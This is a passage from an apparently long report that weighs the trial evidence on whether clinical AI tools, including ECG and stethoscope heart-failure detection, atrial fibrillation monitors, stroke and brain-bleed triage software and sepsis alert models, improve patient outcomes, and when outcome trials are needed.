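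That is consistent with the 2024 trial. The alert concerned one treatable condition and led to only 29 more diagnoses among flagged patients, too few to change the number of deaths in a month. It did not lead to more echocardiograms, which doctors ordered for 37% of flagged patients when they saw the alert and 43% when they did not, though they consulted a cardiologist somewhat more often when they saw it.

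The 2025 trial is also weaker. The researchers had planned to enroll 84,000 patients and count ejection fractions of 35% or less over 90 days. They changed the outcome to 50% or less over 30 days, and updated the public registry more than a year after the last patients enrolled. Taj and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

A proper replication would test the 2024 alert in other hospitals, preferably in other countries, and record what doctors did after each alert. Randomizing whole hospitals would also help, because patients with and without alerts would not compete for the same beds.

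### An AI stethoscope in British general practice

The TRICORDER trial tested an AI stethoscope made by the American company Eko Health. A doctor holds it to the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records heart sounds and a simple ECG. Three algorithms then check for a weak heart, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. Earlier work had found the stethoscope fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.85 for detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less in 2,960 American adults, according to *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*.

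Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive AI-enabled stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue as usual. Together, the practices had about 1.55 million registered patients. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was no higher in practices with the stethoscopes (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The two groups also did not differ in how many patients were diagnosed in the community or through a hospital admission. Where patients are diagnosed is more closely tied to their health, because people first diagnosed during an admission are usually already very ill.

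Many people first heard a different account of the trial. In September 2025, Eko Health (2025) announced a "historic leap" in detecting heart disease early. In 2026, Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* still led with the finding that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, explains that the trial had already finished when the team presented the first results at a conference, and that only the analysis changed. The early analysis compared patients examined with the stethoscope to patients who were not, while the later one compared all the practices randomly assigned to each group.

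Only the comparison of all practices is randomized. Under the trial's published protocol, doctors chose when to use the stethoscope, and Digital Health reports that the patients they examined with it had symptoms of heart failure. Such patients are more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure whichever stethoscope the doctor uses.

The trial's figures suggest that the device caused little of the doubling. Doctors did 12,725 examinations with it, enough for at most 1.8% of the patients in their practices. Suppose that 300 of every 100,000 patients would normally receive a heart failure diagnosis in a year, and that 30 of them are among the 1,800 examined with the device. If the device doubled those 30 diagnoses to 60, total diagnoses would rise by 10%, from 300 to 330. The confidence interval allows a rise of at most 2%. A true doubling among examined patients would fit the data only if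 they were hardly more likely than anyone else to have heart failure, which is implausible if doctors picked patients with symptoms.

The 972 users of the stethoscope in TRICORDER averaged only about 13 examinations each, or roughly one a month, so the trial does not show that the device is useless. According to New Kerala's *AI Stethoscope Doubles Heart Disease Detection in Groundbreaking Trial*, many practices used it less over time because it added steps to their work. A Nigerian trial of 1,232 women during or after pregnancy made screening part of the study instead of leaving it to busy doctors. In that trial, an AI stethoscope and ECG program found weak hearts in 4.1% of women, compared with 2.0% under standard care.

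The FDA cleared Eko's algorithms for detecting atrial fibrillation and heart murmurs in 2020, before the trial began. It cleared the algorithm for detecting a weak heart in spring 2024, while practices were still joining the trial, so American doctors can now use all three.

### More atrial fibrillation found, without clearly fewer strokes

LOOP, a Danish trial published in 2021, shows what can happen when detection improves greatly, although it did not test AI. Svendsen and colleagues randomly assigned 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with at least one other risk factor for stroke to usual care or to a small monitor under the skin that recorded their heart rhythm continuously. The monitor, Medtronic's Reveal LINQ, had FDA clearance. If it detected atrial fibrillation lasting six minutes or more, doctors recommended an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely.

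| Per 1,000 people, over about five years | Usual care | Implanted monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 122 | 318 |
| Started an anticoagulant | 131 | 297 |
| Had a stroke or a clot in another artery | 56 | 45 |
| Had a major bleed | 35 | 43 |

Doctors found more than twice as much atrial fibrillation with the monitor, and most of the patients took the drug, but the trial did not establish that strokes fell. The hazard ratio was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05), which is compatible with a range from about 22 fewer strokes per 1,000 people to 3 more.

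One explanation is that continuous monitoring finds many brief episodes, which are less dangerous than the persistent kind found at a doctor's office. A later trial, ARTESiA, compared the anticoagulant apixaban with aspirin in 4,012 people whose implanted devices had detected short episodes. Apixaban reduced strokes and other clots from 1.24% to 0.78% a year, but increased major bleeding from 0.94% to 1.71%. The drug works in these patients, but their risk of stroke is already low. At those rates, treating the additional 166 people per 1,000 in LOOP for five years would prevent about four strokes and cause about six major bleeds. Treatment might still be worthwhile, because a stroke often does more lasting harm than a bleed, but LOOP was much too small to detect a difference of four strokes per 1,000 people.

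Shorter monitoring has not given a clearer answer. In GUARD-AF, 11,905 Americans aged 70 or over wore an ECG patch for 14 days or had usual care, and the patch did not reduce strokes (American College of Cardiology's *GUARD-AF* (2024)). The trial stopped early because of the pandemic, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The trial report, *Effect of Screening for Undiagnosed Atrial Fibrillation on Stroke Prevention* (2024), notes that no earlier study had established that screening lowers stroke rates. A British trial randomly assigned 5,040 people to usual care or a mailed patch. Over two and a half years, diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and the use of anticoagulants were modestly higher in the patch group (American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025)).

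### Watches that check the pulse

A smartwatch shines light into the skin to follow the pulse, and its software sends a notification if the beats are irregular for long enough. The FDA authorized Apple's software through the De Novo pathway in 2018. MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019) reports that 2,161 of the study's 419,297 participants (0.52%) received a notification over 117 days of monitoring. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether watches prevent strokes.

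In the EQUAL trial, published in January 2026, researchers in the Netherlands randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or over, all at raised risk of stroke, to standard care or to wearing an Apple Watch for at least 12 hours a day. Over six months, doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the standard care group (*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026)). Major cardiovascular events affected 0.9% of each group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026). With only about two people affected in each group, there were far too few events to reveal a benefit or a harm.

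The Heartline trial is large enough to provide more evidence. It enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over and assigned three-quarters of them to use an Apple Watch (*The Heartline Experience*). It tests how the watch and a health app affect diagnosis, treatment and outcomes (Hills, Korjian and colleagues, 2026). The team was due to present results in late March 2026, according to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*. Two features of the design make a fall in strokes harder to detect. Participants had to own an iPhone, and iPhone owners who volunteer for research are probably healthier than most people their age. People in the control group can also buy their own watch.

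Newer studies still concentrate on detection. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a trial of two watches in people who had recently had a stroke. The watches' ability to detect atrial fibrillation depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the device. Missing the briefest episodes may not matter much if those are the least dangerous. A new randomized trial will compare a home blood pressure monitor that detects atrial fibrillation with an ordinary one, but its goal is earlier diagnosis (UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026)).

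### Why the results differ

Differences in patients' risk explain much of the gap between the two trials' results. In the Taiwanese trial, about 23 of every 100 high-risk patients in usual care died within 90 days, so a 31% reduction prevented about seven deaths per 100. In LOOP, fewer than six of every 100 people in usual care had a stroke in five years. The same relative reduction would have prevented strokes in fewer than two people per 100, and only after years of monitoring.

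The people at highest risk are not always the best ones to test, because treatment can also be riskier for them. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that screening people aged 65 to 74 may give a better balance between strokes prevented and bleeding caused than screening everyone aged 75 or over.

How much the staff have to do also matters. The Taiwanese alert reached a doctor who was already responsible for the patient, in a hospital with intensive care nearby. In EAGLE, clinicians had to arrange a scan, and half the time they did not. In TRICORDER, doctors had to remember to pick up a different stethoscope before the software could find anything.

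Finally, someone has to treat what the software finds, and the treatment has to work. Another Taiwanese trial, with 43,234 patients, used AI to check ECGs for a type of heart attack that usually involves a blocked artery. For emergency department patients, the median time until doctors reopened the artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. Time to treatment measures the process of care, not patients' health, but reopening the artery is known to save lives and works better the sooner it happens. The case is much weaker for treating a few minutes of atrial fibrillation in someone who feels well, even if a watch detects it accurately.

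## Do AI alerts for stroke, brain bleeding and sepsis change what happens to patients?

AI alerts can get some patients treated sooner, but there is little good evidence that fewer of them die or become disabled as a result. In the best stroke trial, treatment began about 11 minutes earlier, but the trial was too small to show whether this helped patients. For sepsis, several studies report fewer deaths with AI alerts, but the large ones were not randomized.

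Some triage programs move a suspicious scan up the radiologist's queue, like the imaginary pneumothorax program, while others check scans or patient records and alert the people who would treat the patient. Both kinds are claimed to save time, and how much they save depends on how long patients would otherwise have waited. The software can save at most ten minutes on a scan that a radiologist would have opened within ten minutes anyway, but it could save many hours on one that would have waited overnight.

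### Eleven minutes saved in stroke care

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is a large one, a specialist can often pull the clot out through a thin tube. This procedure, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner it happens. Saver and colleagues (2016) pooled five randomized trials and estimated that, for every 1,000 patients whose artery doctors reopened, doing so 15 minutes sooner would allow about 25 more to live independently three months later.

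Viz.ai makes software that looks for these blockages. The hospital's scanner sends images of the brain's arteries to a remote server, which analyzes them in less than five minutes on average. If the software finds a likely blockage, it sends an alert to the whole stroke team's phones, and the team can view the images and message each other in the same app. The FDA authorized the software in 2018. In the company's tests, the alert reached a specialist about 50 minutes sooner than the usual phone call.

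Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested how much that head start speeds up treatment. They ran a stepped-wedge trial at four stroke hospitals in the Houston area. All four hospitals got the software, but at different times and in random order, except that the researchers put the main teaching hospital last because it had so many trainees to prepare. The trial included 243 patients who came through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy.

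| | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 140 | 103 |
| Median time from arrival to start of thrombectomy | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Able to live independently after 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 31% | 13% |

After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the software saved 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Most of the gain came between the scan and the start of the procedure, when the alert arrives. The software did not clearly speed up treatment with clot-dissolving drugs or shorten hospital stays.

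The trial did not establish any effect on disability. The adjusted odds ratio for living independently was 1.3 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 4.0). Such a wide interval suggests the researchers had 90-day results for only a minority of the patients. By Saver's estimate, starting treatment 11 minutes sooner should help about two more patients in every 100 to live independently, and a trial of 243 people could not detect so small a difference even with complete results.

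Saving eleven minutes could hardly explain why 18 fewer of every 100 patients died. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues did not adjust the death rates for differences between the groups, and they write that the explanation "is not immediately clear". They point out that fewer patients in the later group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, which is especially dangerous (13% compared with 21%). The later group also had slightly less visible brain damage on their first scans. In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients without the software come from the earlier months, so anything else that changed during the year could also have affected survival.

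The trial is better evidence about treatment speed, because treatment times did not drift noticeably within either period. But it tested AI, a messaging app and staff training together. Staff also knew colleagues could now see how quickly they responded, which alone may have made them faster. A group chat started by hand by a scanner technician might have saved some of the same minutes. The trial also excluded patients who did not have a thrombectomy, so it cannot show how many alerts were false or whether the software led to more patients being treated.

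The software may save more time when a patient first goes to a small hospital that cannot do thrombectomies. The Houston trial excluded these patients. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a study by Field and colleagues of 262 patients, in which transfers from small hospitals became 37 minutes faster after the hospitals began using Viz.ai's software, and treatment at the main hospital began 15 minutes sooner. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment, in 222 patients at one hospital. Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals adopted the software, when American stroke hospitals were already under pressure to speed up. One of Akhter's co-authors works for Viz.ai.

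### Brain bleeding and the radiologist's queue

Other strokes happen because an artery bursts, and a head injury can also cause bleeding in or around the brain. A CT scan shows the blood, and radiologists seldom miss it once they open the scan. Software can therefore help mainly by getting them to open it sooner.

The time an alert saves depends on how long the scan would otherwise have waited. Arbabshirani and colleagues (2018) built a program at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, and ran it for three months on 347 head scans that doctors had ordered as routine. It moved 94 to the urgent list, and radiologists found bleeding in 60 of those. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the scans that moved up, compared with 512 minutes for routine scans. This large saving applies only to patients whose doctors had not suspected an emergency.

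Commercial products have had smaller effects. O'Neill and colleagues (2021) introduced one in stages at a busy academic hospital. Neither a pop-up window on a side monitor nor a mark beside the scan in the radiologist's list shortened the wait. The wait fell only when flagged scans moved up the list, to about 12 minutes compared with 15 for unflagged scans. The gain was largest for scans ordered as routine, as at Geisinger.

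Savage and colleagues (2024) evaluated another commercial system, which used pop-up alerts, on 9,954 head scans at one American center. Radiologists worked without the alerts in the first phase and with them in the second. For scans that showed bleeding, the finished report took an average of 147 minutes without the alerts and 150 with them. Radiologists were right more than 99% of the time in both phases. Report times may not capture some of the alerts' benefit, because radiologists often phone the treating doctor about a bleed before finishing the report. Still, the result fits O'Neill's finding that pop-ups did not speed up reading.

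None of these three studies measured deaths or disability, and none was randomized. There is some reason to think large time savings would help. In a trial of 7,036 patients with bleeding in the brain, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested a package of early treatment that included lowering blood pressure within an hour and reversing blood thinners. Patients who received the package had about 14% lower odds of a worse outcome. Software that makes such treatment possible might well help a patient whose scan would otherwise have waited eight hours, but saving three minutes is unlikely to matter much.

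If the software misses a patient's small bleed, that patient waits behind everyone it flagged, including those flagged by mistake. A fair test would therefore count outcomes for everyone who had a head scan.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is harder to recognize than a stroke or brain bleed because no single scan or test confirms it, and its early signs, such as fever and confusion, also occur in many other illnesses. Prompt antibiotics and fluids can save lives, so hospitals have good reason to want an early warning.

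The health-records company Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, although the FDA does not appear to have cleared it. The model regularly calculates a risk score for every patient from their existing records. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

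The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. These are the results scaled to 1,000 stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement is partly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated each case from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Singh's point seems right, because a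 warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor has acted.

### A model that followed the doctors

A later study looked more closely at this problem of timing. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the model's scores for about 77,000 adults at the same hospital. They calculated its accuracy several times, each time throwing away more of the later scores:

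| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Only before the first sign of any treatment for sepsis | 0.47 |

The first three figures come from the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’*, and the last from a 2 Minute Medicine summary. The model was no better than chance at the stage when a warning would have been most useful.

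The likely reason is that patient records reflect what doctors already suspect. Suppose a doctor becomes worried about a patient at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model's score rises at 10:15, partly because of those orders. At 14:00 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the score with the criteria will credit the model with a warning of nearly four hours, even though the doctor acted 15 minutes before the score rose. In the Michigan data, signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases.

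The same problem can affect any model trained on hospital records. Ordinary accuracy studies do not reveal it, because the model does give higher scores to patients with sepsis.

### What a false alarm costs

In the 2021 test, 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, so a nurse would have to check about eight patients to find one case (1 / 0.12 ≈ 8.3). If each check took ten minutes, finding one case would take about 83 minutes, even if the nurse responded only to each patient's first alert.

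That effort might be worthwhile to save a life, but doctors had already recognized most of these cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. The model issued alerts during 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert could have sped up. At ten minutes per patient, that would take more than six hours.

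People who get mostly false alarms learn to ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue. The 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. If staff at Michigan had acknowledged 13% of alerts at random, about 3 of the 66 patients with sepsis in every 1,000 stays would have had an alert acknowledged. Staff can probably do better than random because they know their patients, but they cannot tell which alerts are true without checking.

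Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The new version's accuracy therefore seems to depend little on doctors already suspecting sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

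The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. That is about twice the share for the old version at the same sensitivity. The study also left out up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site, because the new version is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version affects deaths.

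The burden of false alerts also looks heavier when researchers count each prediction instead of each patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version both ways, using 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they checked, for every hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. They used the version without local adjustment, so a hospital that tunes the model may do better.

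Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. This makes the software less annoying, but if the first alert is false, a later true alert can be muted. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

### TREWS and the doctors who answered quickly

The best-known evidence of fewer deaths comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins University. When TREWS flags a patient, a doctor or nurse can confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The study compared patients whose alert a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours with the rest.

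The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly were less likely to die in the hospital, with an adjusted difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% in relative terms. They also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

But every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. Response times weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect survival. Doctors on a well-staffed ward may be quicker both to confirm alerts and to notice other problems. Patients with a confusing mix of illnesses may be both harder to diagnose and more likely to die than those with textbook symptoms. The researchers adjusted for many differences in patients' health, but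 hospital records contain little about how busy or attentive the staff were.

The same result could appear even if the alert had no effect. Some doctors might recognize sepsis early without the software. They would confirm the alert promptly because they had already recognized the sepsis, and their patients would do better because they were treated early. Patients of slower doctors would do worse, so the comparison would seem to favor the alert.

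A real effect is still plausible, because earlier antibiotics help in severe sepsis and the hospitals worked hard to fit TREWS into the staff's routine. But the 18.7% figure comes from cases where staff responded promptly. A hospital that installs the software would probably see a smaller effect on its overall death rate, because some staff will respond late and others would have acted just as soon without it.

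### COMPOSER and the forecast

The University of California San Diego developed another program, COMPOSER, and began using it in two emergency departments in December 2022. It alerts nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. To limit false alarms, its designers had it label a patient "indeterminate" when the patient's data differ too much from the data it was trained on. Nurses each received fewer than two alerts a month and closed only about 6% of alerts without responding.

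*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. The study used the earlier data to forecast what the death rate would have been without COMPOSER, accounting for the season, longer-term trends and how ill the patients were.

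| | Death rate in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Before COMPOSER | 10.3% |
| Forecast without COMPOSER | 11.4% |
| With COMPOSER | 9.5% |

The reported benefit is the gap between the last two rows, 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), which the researchers translate into 22 lives. Deaths actually fell by only 0.8 points from the earlier period, a change that chance could easily produce. More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on the forecast that deaths would have risen. A rise is plausible because the five months were mostly winter, but a somewhat different forecast would have changed the estimated benefit.

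An alert can also lower the recorded death rate among patients with sepsis without saving lives. The usual definition of sepsis requires that a doctor suspected an infection, which researchers infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts doctors to order these for more patients with mild illness, more mild cases will count as sepsis, and the death rate will fall. The study's figures are consistent with this. The two departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 afterward, while deaths among them stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. However, winter infections could also explain the increase in cases, and patients' organ damage at the onset of sepsis was similar in both periods, which is evidence against a large shift toward mild cases.

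Boussina and colleagues found some evidence of better care. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of tests and treatments rose to 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. Deaths fell clearly at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many poorer patients. The researchers acknowledge that the study cannot prove cause and effect and that they did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

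### Randomized trials of sepsis alerts

The randomized trials of AI alerts for sepsis are small. Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017) assigned 142 intensive care patients to an AI alert or to the hospital's usual alert. Six of 67 patients died with the AI and 16 of 75 without it, but there were too few deaths for this difference to be reliable. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one Thai hospital in which 68% of patients with sepsis in the AI group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. Only three of the review's 11 studies looked at anything beyond accuracy.

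Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested the first version of the Epic model by randomly assigning 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to usual care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of the hospital over the next four weeks (a median of 24.1, compared with 22.5). Nobody seems to have replicated the result, but it suggests that a mediocre model can help if a hospital makes someone, here a pharmacist, responsible for acting on its alerts.

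The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a system that used a simple rule instead of machine learning. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Arabi and colleagues (2024) tested it in a stepped-wedge trial on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, with about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, patients on wards with the alert were 15% less likely to die in the hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

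This makes it more believable that TREWS and COMPOSER prevent deaths, since their alerts are meant to shorten the same delay. It also raises the standard for AI, because a hospital that already has a simple alert needs to know whether an AI program would save more lives. No large trial seems to have compared the two.

### The first FDA-cleared continuous sepsis monitor

On April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's commercial sepsis monitor, which was developed from TREWS. The company is a Johns Hopkins spinoff founded by Suchi Saria, according to Healthcare Dive. The monitor uses 115 pieces of information from the patient's record and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High" when the risk passes a threshold.

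The FDA cleared the monitor through the 510(k) route, finding it substantially equivalent to its predicate, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis, even though the two are used differently. The ImmunoScore makes a single prediction after a doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture, while the new device continuously checks all adult patients, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

The clinical evidence in the agency's summary is an accuracy study of 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals. Doctors later reviewed the records to decide which patients had had sepsis, except for cases that a computer had classed as clearly free of it. The device flagged 185 of the 233 patients with sepsis (79.4%) within 24 hours of its onset and correctly left 89.5% of the others unflagged. The company's target was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 80% for each figure. The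 device met the target for patients without sepsis but missed it for patients with sepsis, where the lower end was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the device based on the evidence as a whole.

The new monitor seems considerably more accurate than the first Epic model, although the two studies timed sepsis differently. Their rates of correct flags, 11.7% for the monitor and 12% for Epic, aren't directly comparable because the FDA figure for the monitor counts every flag, including several for the same patient, while the Epic figure counts each patient once. Counted by hospital visit, the FDA's numbers give 185 correct flags and 784 false alarms, so about 19% of flagged patients had sepsis and staff would check about five patients for each case. Sepsis was also less common in the monitor's study, at 3% of visits compared with nearly 7% in the Epic test. If the Epic model had the same sensitivity and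 specificity at a hospital where 3% of patients have sepsis, staff would have to check about 18 patients for each case.

The main weakness of the evidence is timing. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so some correct flags may have come too late to be a warning. The device's inputs include medications and requests for specialist advice, which can reflect a doctor's existing suspicion, as they did in the first Epic model. The summary doesn't report accuracy for the period before doctors began tests or treatment, which would be the best check on the company's claim that this is the first cleared product to flag sepsis before a clinician suspects it (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*).

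The same announcement says that patients with sepsis are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on the alerts in time. That figure comes from the 2022 TREWS study, which compared fast and slow responses to alerts, and not from the study that the FDA reviewed, whose summary contains no data on deaths. In September 2026 Medicare approved an additional payment to hospitals that use the monitor, according to Bayesian Health (2026), so more hospitals may soon install it. If they switched it on in a random order, as the Saudi wards did with their simpler alert, they could find out whether it reduces deaths.

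## When is an outcome trial needed, and how large must it be?

An AI device needs an outcome trial when it changes which patients get treated, or how, and earlier research cannot show whether the change makes them healthier. Sepsis alerts and software that finds additional atrial fibrillation meet this description, but many devices on the FDA's list do not. A trial may need anywhere from about a thousand patients to more than a million, depending on how common the outcome is and how much the device might change it.

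### Devices that only measure or clean up images

One objection to requiring trials of every device is that much of the software, such as the programs built into scanners, has little to do with diagnosis. A trial testing whether slightly less grainy CT scans reduce deaths would be very expensive and would almost certainly detect no effect, because any effect would be too small to measure.

The objection is right about such devices, but they still need careful testing. Noise-reduction software can smooth away a small tumor along with the noise, so its maker should show that radiologists find as many abnormalities on the processed images as on ordinary ones. Errors in measuring software matter most near the values at which doctors change treatment. Suppose doctors offer a treatment to patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less. If a program's readings are four points too high, patients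 whose true value is 32% to 35% would miss the treatment. Researchers can find such an error by comparing the program's readings with standard measurements.

The evidence that software needs can depend on how a hospital uses it. If a doctor orders a bone density measurement and the software takes it from a CT scan, the software does the same job as an older test. But if the hospital runs the software on every chest CT, it is screening for weak bones and will find them in many people whose doctors were not looking for them. There may be no evidence on whether treating those people helps.

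### When accuracy is enough

Lord, Irwig and Simes argued in 2006 that accuracy studies can be sufficient if a new test finds the same cases as an older one and trials have already shown that treatment works for those cases. Those trials enrolled patients whom the older test had identified, so their results still apply if the new test identifies the same patients. The new test may then be worth having because it is safer, faster or cheaper.

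Two tests with equal sensitivity may find different cases. If each finds 90 of the same 100 cancers, the number found by both could be anywhere from 80 to 90. Researchers therefore need to use both tests on the same people and look at the cases where the results differ.

The argument is less simple when the new test finds more disease. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, set out what doctors must then assume. The additional patients must be at high enough risk to need treatment, and treatment must reduce their risk by about the same proportion as in other patients. The benefit must also outweigh the harm to people who get false alarms.

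The brief episodes of atrial fibrillation that heart monitors find may not meet the first condition, because these patients' risk of stroke is so low that the major bleeds caused by treatment could outnumber the strokes it prevents.

Something similar seems to have happened with blood clots in the lungs. Anderson and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 1,417 patients with suspected clots to a CT scan or an older kind of lung scan. Doctors diagnosed clots in 19.2% of the CT group and 14.2% of the other group. Yet among patients told they had no clot, only 0.4% of the CT group and 1.0% of the other group developed one over the next three months, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the additional clots found by CT may not have needed treatment. *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, by Staub, Lord and colleagues, uses these two scans as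 an example of a more sensitive test that finds milder disease.

By this reasoning, a company that advertises its software as finding what doctors miss has a weaker case for relying on accuracy alone. If radiologists using the software in MASAI had found the same cancers with less work, accuracy would have largely justified it. They found 29% more cancers, so it was unclear whether the additional ones were dangerous.

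Even a test's effect on treatment may be a poor guide to its effect on patients' health. *Systematic review of the effects of care*, a review of rules that help doctors diagnose disease, cites an analysis of many randomized trials of diagnostic tests in which a test's effect on later tests and treatments did not correlate with its effect on patients. Some of the trials may have been too small to measure the effect on patients well, which would hide a real correlation. Still, the finding is a reason to check any claim that better decisions must have led to better health.

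Some researchers go further than Lord, Irwig and Simes. According to *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, Schünemann and colleagues held in 2008 that doctors should not routinely use a test that fails to improve patients' health, however accurate it is. That seems too strict unless less pain and risk count as better health, because it would otherwise rule out routine use of a needle-free test that gives the same results as a biopsy.

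### Delay and double standards

Patients can die while doctors wait for a trial's results. If the Taiwanese ECG alert does prevent seven deaths per 1,000 patients, a hospital that admits 20,000 similar patients a year and waits three years for a second trial would have about 420 deaths that the alert could have prevented.

Adopting a tool before a trial can also be expensive. American clinics paid for computer-aided detection on mammograms for years before large studies found no benefit. A trial need not keep a tool from everyone. A hospital group that cannot install software everywhere at once can randomize the order in which its sites receive it, then compare outcomes at sites with and without it, with little or no additional delay.

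The delay is harder to justify when a tool can do little harm. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association has warned that extending monitoring requirements to lower-risk tools could create unnecessary barriers and draw attention away from riskier ones. The association is also concerned that small and rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor complex AI.

Another objection is that other diagnostic tests face no higher standard. Stewart and colleagues argued in a 2024 article that doctors adopted much of medical imaging based on accuracy studies and expert consensus (summarized in Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson observe in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* that doctors and the public assume diagnostic tests are effective, although researchers rarely test them in randomized trials.

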